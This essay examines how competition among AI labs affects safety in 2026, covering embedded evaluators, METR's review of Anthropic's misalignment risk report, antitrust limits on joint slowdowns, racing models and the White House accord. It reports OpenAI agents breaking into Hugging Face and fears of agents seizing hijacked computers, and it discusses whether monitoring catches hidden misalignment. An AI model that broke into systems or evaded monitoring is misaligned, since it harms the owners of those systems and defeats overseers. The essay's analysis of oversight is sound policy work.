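Labs can compete on safety more easily if someone independent can check their claims. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

Evaluators gained much closer access that autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four may publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

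OpenAI's announcement came a month after Anthropic's, which is consistent with labs copying one another's good practices. But both companies had just dealt with serious incidents, and both had signed an accord with the White House that requires outside auditors. It is impossible to say how much imitation, the incidents and the accord each contributed.

Rivalry also limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid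 Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the information was commercially sensitive and publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Both of McCandlish's reasons depend on a company having competitors. A company with no rivals could have shown the public far more of the evidence without helping anyone else overtake it or move faster.

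### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The new version of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish regular reports on the dangers of its models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, because the models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm in secret and were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour. It also argues that if they did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

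In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

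The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access the company announced that month. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The finding matters for competition because limited capability keeps models safe only temporarily. Every lab is trying to make its models more capable as fast as it can, while the other two supports for safety take time to build. If rivalry shortens that time, low risk in 2026 is poor evidence that later models will be low-risk too.

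A second review suggests the limit may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also revised its definition of the main threshold in July. Under the new wording, a model does not cross it merely by keeping progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. The company said the threshold had proved difficult to define, which is believable, and no witness has connected the change to competitors. However, the later a model counts as crossing the threshold, the later the promises in the appendix begin to apply.

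### How much can be blamed on competition

The cases differ in who makes the connection to rivals and in how well another explanation fits.

| Change | Who links it to rivals | Other explanation | Competition as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause | Anthropic | Unclear tests, infeasible security | Documented |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | OpenAI | None given | Documented |
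| Evidence removed from METR's assessment | Anthropic | None that does not involve rivals | Documented |
| Nine days to test GPT-4o | Anonymous insiders | A tight schedule of OpenAI's own making | Plausible, with good testimony |
| Days of testing in 2025 | Press reports based on insiders | Automated tests, smaller updates | Plausible |
| Google's late model card | Google, for the pace of releases only | The "experimental" label | Plausible |
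| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | Nobody | A changed view of the risk | Unsupported |

Two more changes belong with the last row. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed dangerous capabilities, in August 2026 and said that other teams had taken over the work, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released its first model under that standard. It said this was because the dangers in question did not depend on theft by insiders. Only the timing suggests that competition drove either change.

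There is also no evidence that a competitor's upcoming release led any of these labs to release a model it believed likely to cause a catastrophe. The record does not support the broader claim that competition has made testing worse overall. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it had far fewer rivals, and no lab had published a framework for catastrophic risks or routinely tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Testers now have less time for each model than they had for GPT-4, but they check for more kinds of danger than labs did in 2020.

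## Whether competing labs can slow down together

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that the late stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

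OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI, and to assist it instead, could make the leading lab safer by removing the threat of being overtaken. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, that threat leads the lab to take fewer precautions. But the leader has to believe the promise, and OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, so no other lab could rely on the promise when deciding how careful to be. In the early years, the lab most likely to qualify was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders distrusted its leader.

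There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The merger talks with Anthropic in November 2023 followed Altman's dismissal, not a claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

It is also doubtful whether the promise still stands. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise as one way it had tied its own incentives to a good outcome. Another was the limit on investors' profits, which it removed in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omitted the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). The old Charter, which still contained the promise, remained on its website in June.

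Altman's views that month give a reason for the change. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help any one lab finish first.

### Why each lab waits for the others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but none of them can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, so both continue even though they would prefer that both stop.

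At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), distinguishes two cases. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops, but otherwise to continue, so each firm mainly needs to be sure that the other will stop.

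It is hard for a lab to be sure that its rivals will slow down too. A lab can agree to slow down and then continue in private, because outsiders usually see a model only when the lab releases it. An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. The labs' safety frameworks already account for the possibility of careless competitors, and competition law limits what rivals may promise each other.

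### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn some, such as a bare promise by competitors to produce less, without hearing arguments about their benefits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

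Safety concerns may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law for labs that agree to slow down. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

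The law still permits labs to do a good deal. A lab may slow down on its own. Labs may jointly ask the government to set a limit, and they may obey one that Congress imposes. Cooperation that produces more safety research is also easier to defend than an agreement to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared safety methods, pooled computing and common standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and six companies share some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead's list also includes an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold, which carries the most obvious legal risk because it limits output directly.

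The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and reduces the damages that registered projects might have to pay, but Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing agreements. The government also had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for some projects, but it withdrew them in December 2024. It asked for views on new guidelines in early 2026 and had not issued any by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

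Competition lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* gives several of their views:

- John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs chose their words badly. Economists who study competition look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its purpose. The labs could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.
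- David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. In his view, the law protects restrictions that are a necessary part of a useful collaboration.
- Roger Alford, a law professor who was once a senior official in the same division, warns that labs could break the law by agreeing not to adopt safety measures.

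Alford's case has a precedent in Europe. Carmakers cooperated on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Labs could risk a similar fine if they agreed on a common safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

The question was still open in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* invited contributors to debate whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or existing law was enough.

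### When slowing down pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between these. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety knowledge can handle. Once the more capable firm exceeds that limit, a disaster can happen at any time, at a yearly rate λ (the hazard), and would permanently end both firms' profits.

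A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose the two firms start level at the safety threshold, and the hazard beyond it is constant. If both pace themselves to match safety knowledge, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year with no risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the firms face the hazard. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and costs λ in risk. Joint pacing is at least as profitable when

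λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With invented values of *g* = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both pace, so pacing is worthwhile once the hazard, λ, reaches 10% a year. If firms also discount future profits by 30% a year, joint pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5 years of current profit, and joint racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 + λ − 0.2) years.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
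|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing, but not joint pacing |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 35% | 5.0 | 2.2 | Pacing, but not racing by both whatever happens |

The firms care only about their own profits, so they accept a great deal of risk. At a hazard of 9% a year, which gives about a 59% chance of a disaster within ten years, both would rather race than slow down.

The first two columns of values compare what the firms would earn by acting together, but each firm can choose only its own speed. An arrangement lasts only if neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Joint pacing meets this condition at the same 10% and above, provided each firm can see the other's progress immediately. A firm that breaks away then knows its rival will start racing too, so it can expect to earn only what it would if both raced.

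Racing meets the condition at higher hazards, up to (1 − *g*)α, which is 30% here. When both firms slow down, each loses growth from its own slower progress but regains some because its rival also slows. A leader that slows down alone regains nothing, so it will slow down only if the hazard it avoids is greater than the full (1 − *g*)α.

Between 10% and 30%, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to. A voluntary agreement can help most in this range, because it only has to change what the firms expect of each other. Below 10%, each firm would gain by breaking the agreement, so only an outside rule could slow them down.

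Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 4% and 12%. Starting a pause late makes cooperation harder, because in this model systems already beyond the threshold remain dangerous during the pause. At a hazard of 15%, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause if safety knowledge needed more than about a year to catch up.

### Hidden progress and distrust

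The result changes when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that starts racing in secret pulls ahead until its rival finds out. Both then run at full speed, so the rival never catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 15%, their formula implies that pacing can continue despite a lag of about 15 months. At a hazard of 11%, the lag can be only three months. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before it made them generally available.

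Evaluators who work inside the labs could reveal that a lab was secretly speeding up long before a release, which is a strong argument for having them. But the other labs need to see their findings, and Anthropic has already kept some of METR's evidence from its competitors. Perhaps an evaluator could report whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace without explaining how it made its progress.

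*Racing to Ruin*, which came out two months earlier, treats stopping as permanent and assumes the danger comes from further development, not from existing systems. In its model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end. When it is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough.

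Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard, but real labs don't. If one lab estimates the hazard at 5% a year and another at 15%, they will disagree about whether they need an agreement.

### From a staff petition to a White House accord

The labs' employees made the first large public move of 2026 on 28 July, when they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, and the number reached 1,386 by mid-September. The blogger Simon Willison listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. It did not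 call for an immediate slowdown. On 29 July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, Axios reported.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI was increasingly building its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about that summer. He had also been alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

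He thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law required it.
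3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express) and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" (*Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India) but offered no policy of his own.

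Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would not have prevented the incident that worried Amodei, because, according to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

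Amodei and Altman also differed over the government's role. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or "at least enable", talks between labs. Altman welcomed federal rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California. They allege an illegal agreement to slow AI, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Those statements show that the companies' leaders shared a goal, but the plaintiffs would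 have to prove that the leaders also agreed to act on it together.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document asks each company for

- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended,
- a team to check that the controls work,
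- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the other three.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A voluntary accord cannot exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act. The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI, and in Gan's model it would not change any lab's reason to hurry.

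Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still thought that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026).

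On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then, Reuters reports.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

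According to Clubic, Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted an exemption from competition law as a pretext for a cartel. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the labs had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging". Critics also noted that Anthropic was about to go public, and some read the essay as marketing.

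Amodei gave critics of coordination some support by writing that it would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is also what companies in a cartel want. But a lab that expects to lose its business by being careful will not agree to a slowdown, so any voluntary plan has to offer labs some protection for their business.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading labs depends on which labs it restricts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only a firm at the frontier slows down, while a firm that is behind races until it catches up. That kind of limit would help newcomers. A rule that slowed every lab equally would preserve the current ranking, and small companies would have the most trouble covering the cost of auditors and evaluators. aicentral points out that the firms that write a safety standard can also influence when a competitor may release its model.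 This is a good reason for someone other than the leading labs to set the limits.

Mark Zuckerberg doubted that labs needed to coordinate. He argued that they already had a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers would never buy a dangerous product. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, before any customer could judge the model.

### China

According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Someone who takes the danger seriously can still share his worry about China, because American labs can slow down only while they stay ahead of labs outside the agreement.

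Amodei wants to protect that lead by limiting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and strengthening measures against the theft and copying of American models. Alberto thinks China is far enough behind that the US could slow down without losing its lead.

Chinese state media objected for the opposite reason. *China Daily* called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper speaks for a government with an interest in catching up, but it identified a real difficulty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower has no reason to object to the leader's slowdown because it is free to catch up. Under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States tried to keep it behind, so China would have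 much less to gain by joining.

The United States and China have begun with something smaller than a joint slowdown. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use it to warn the other about an accident without giving up any competitive advantage.
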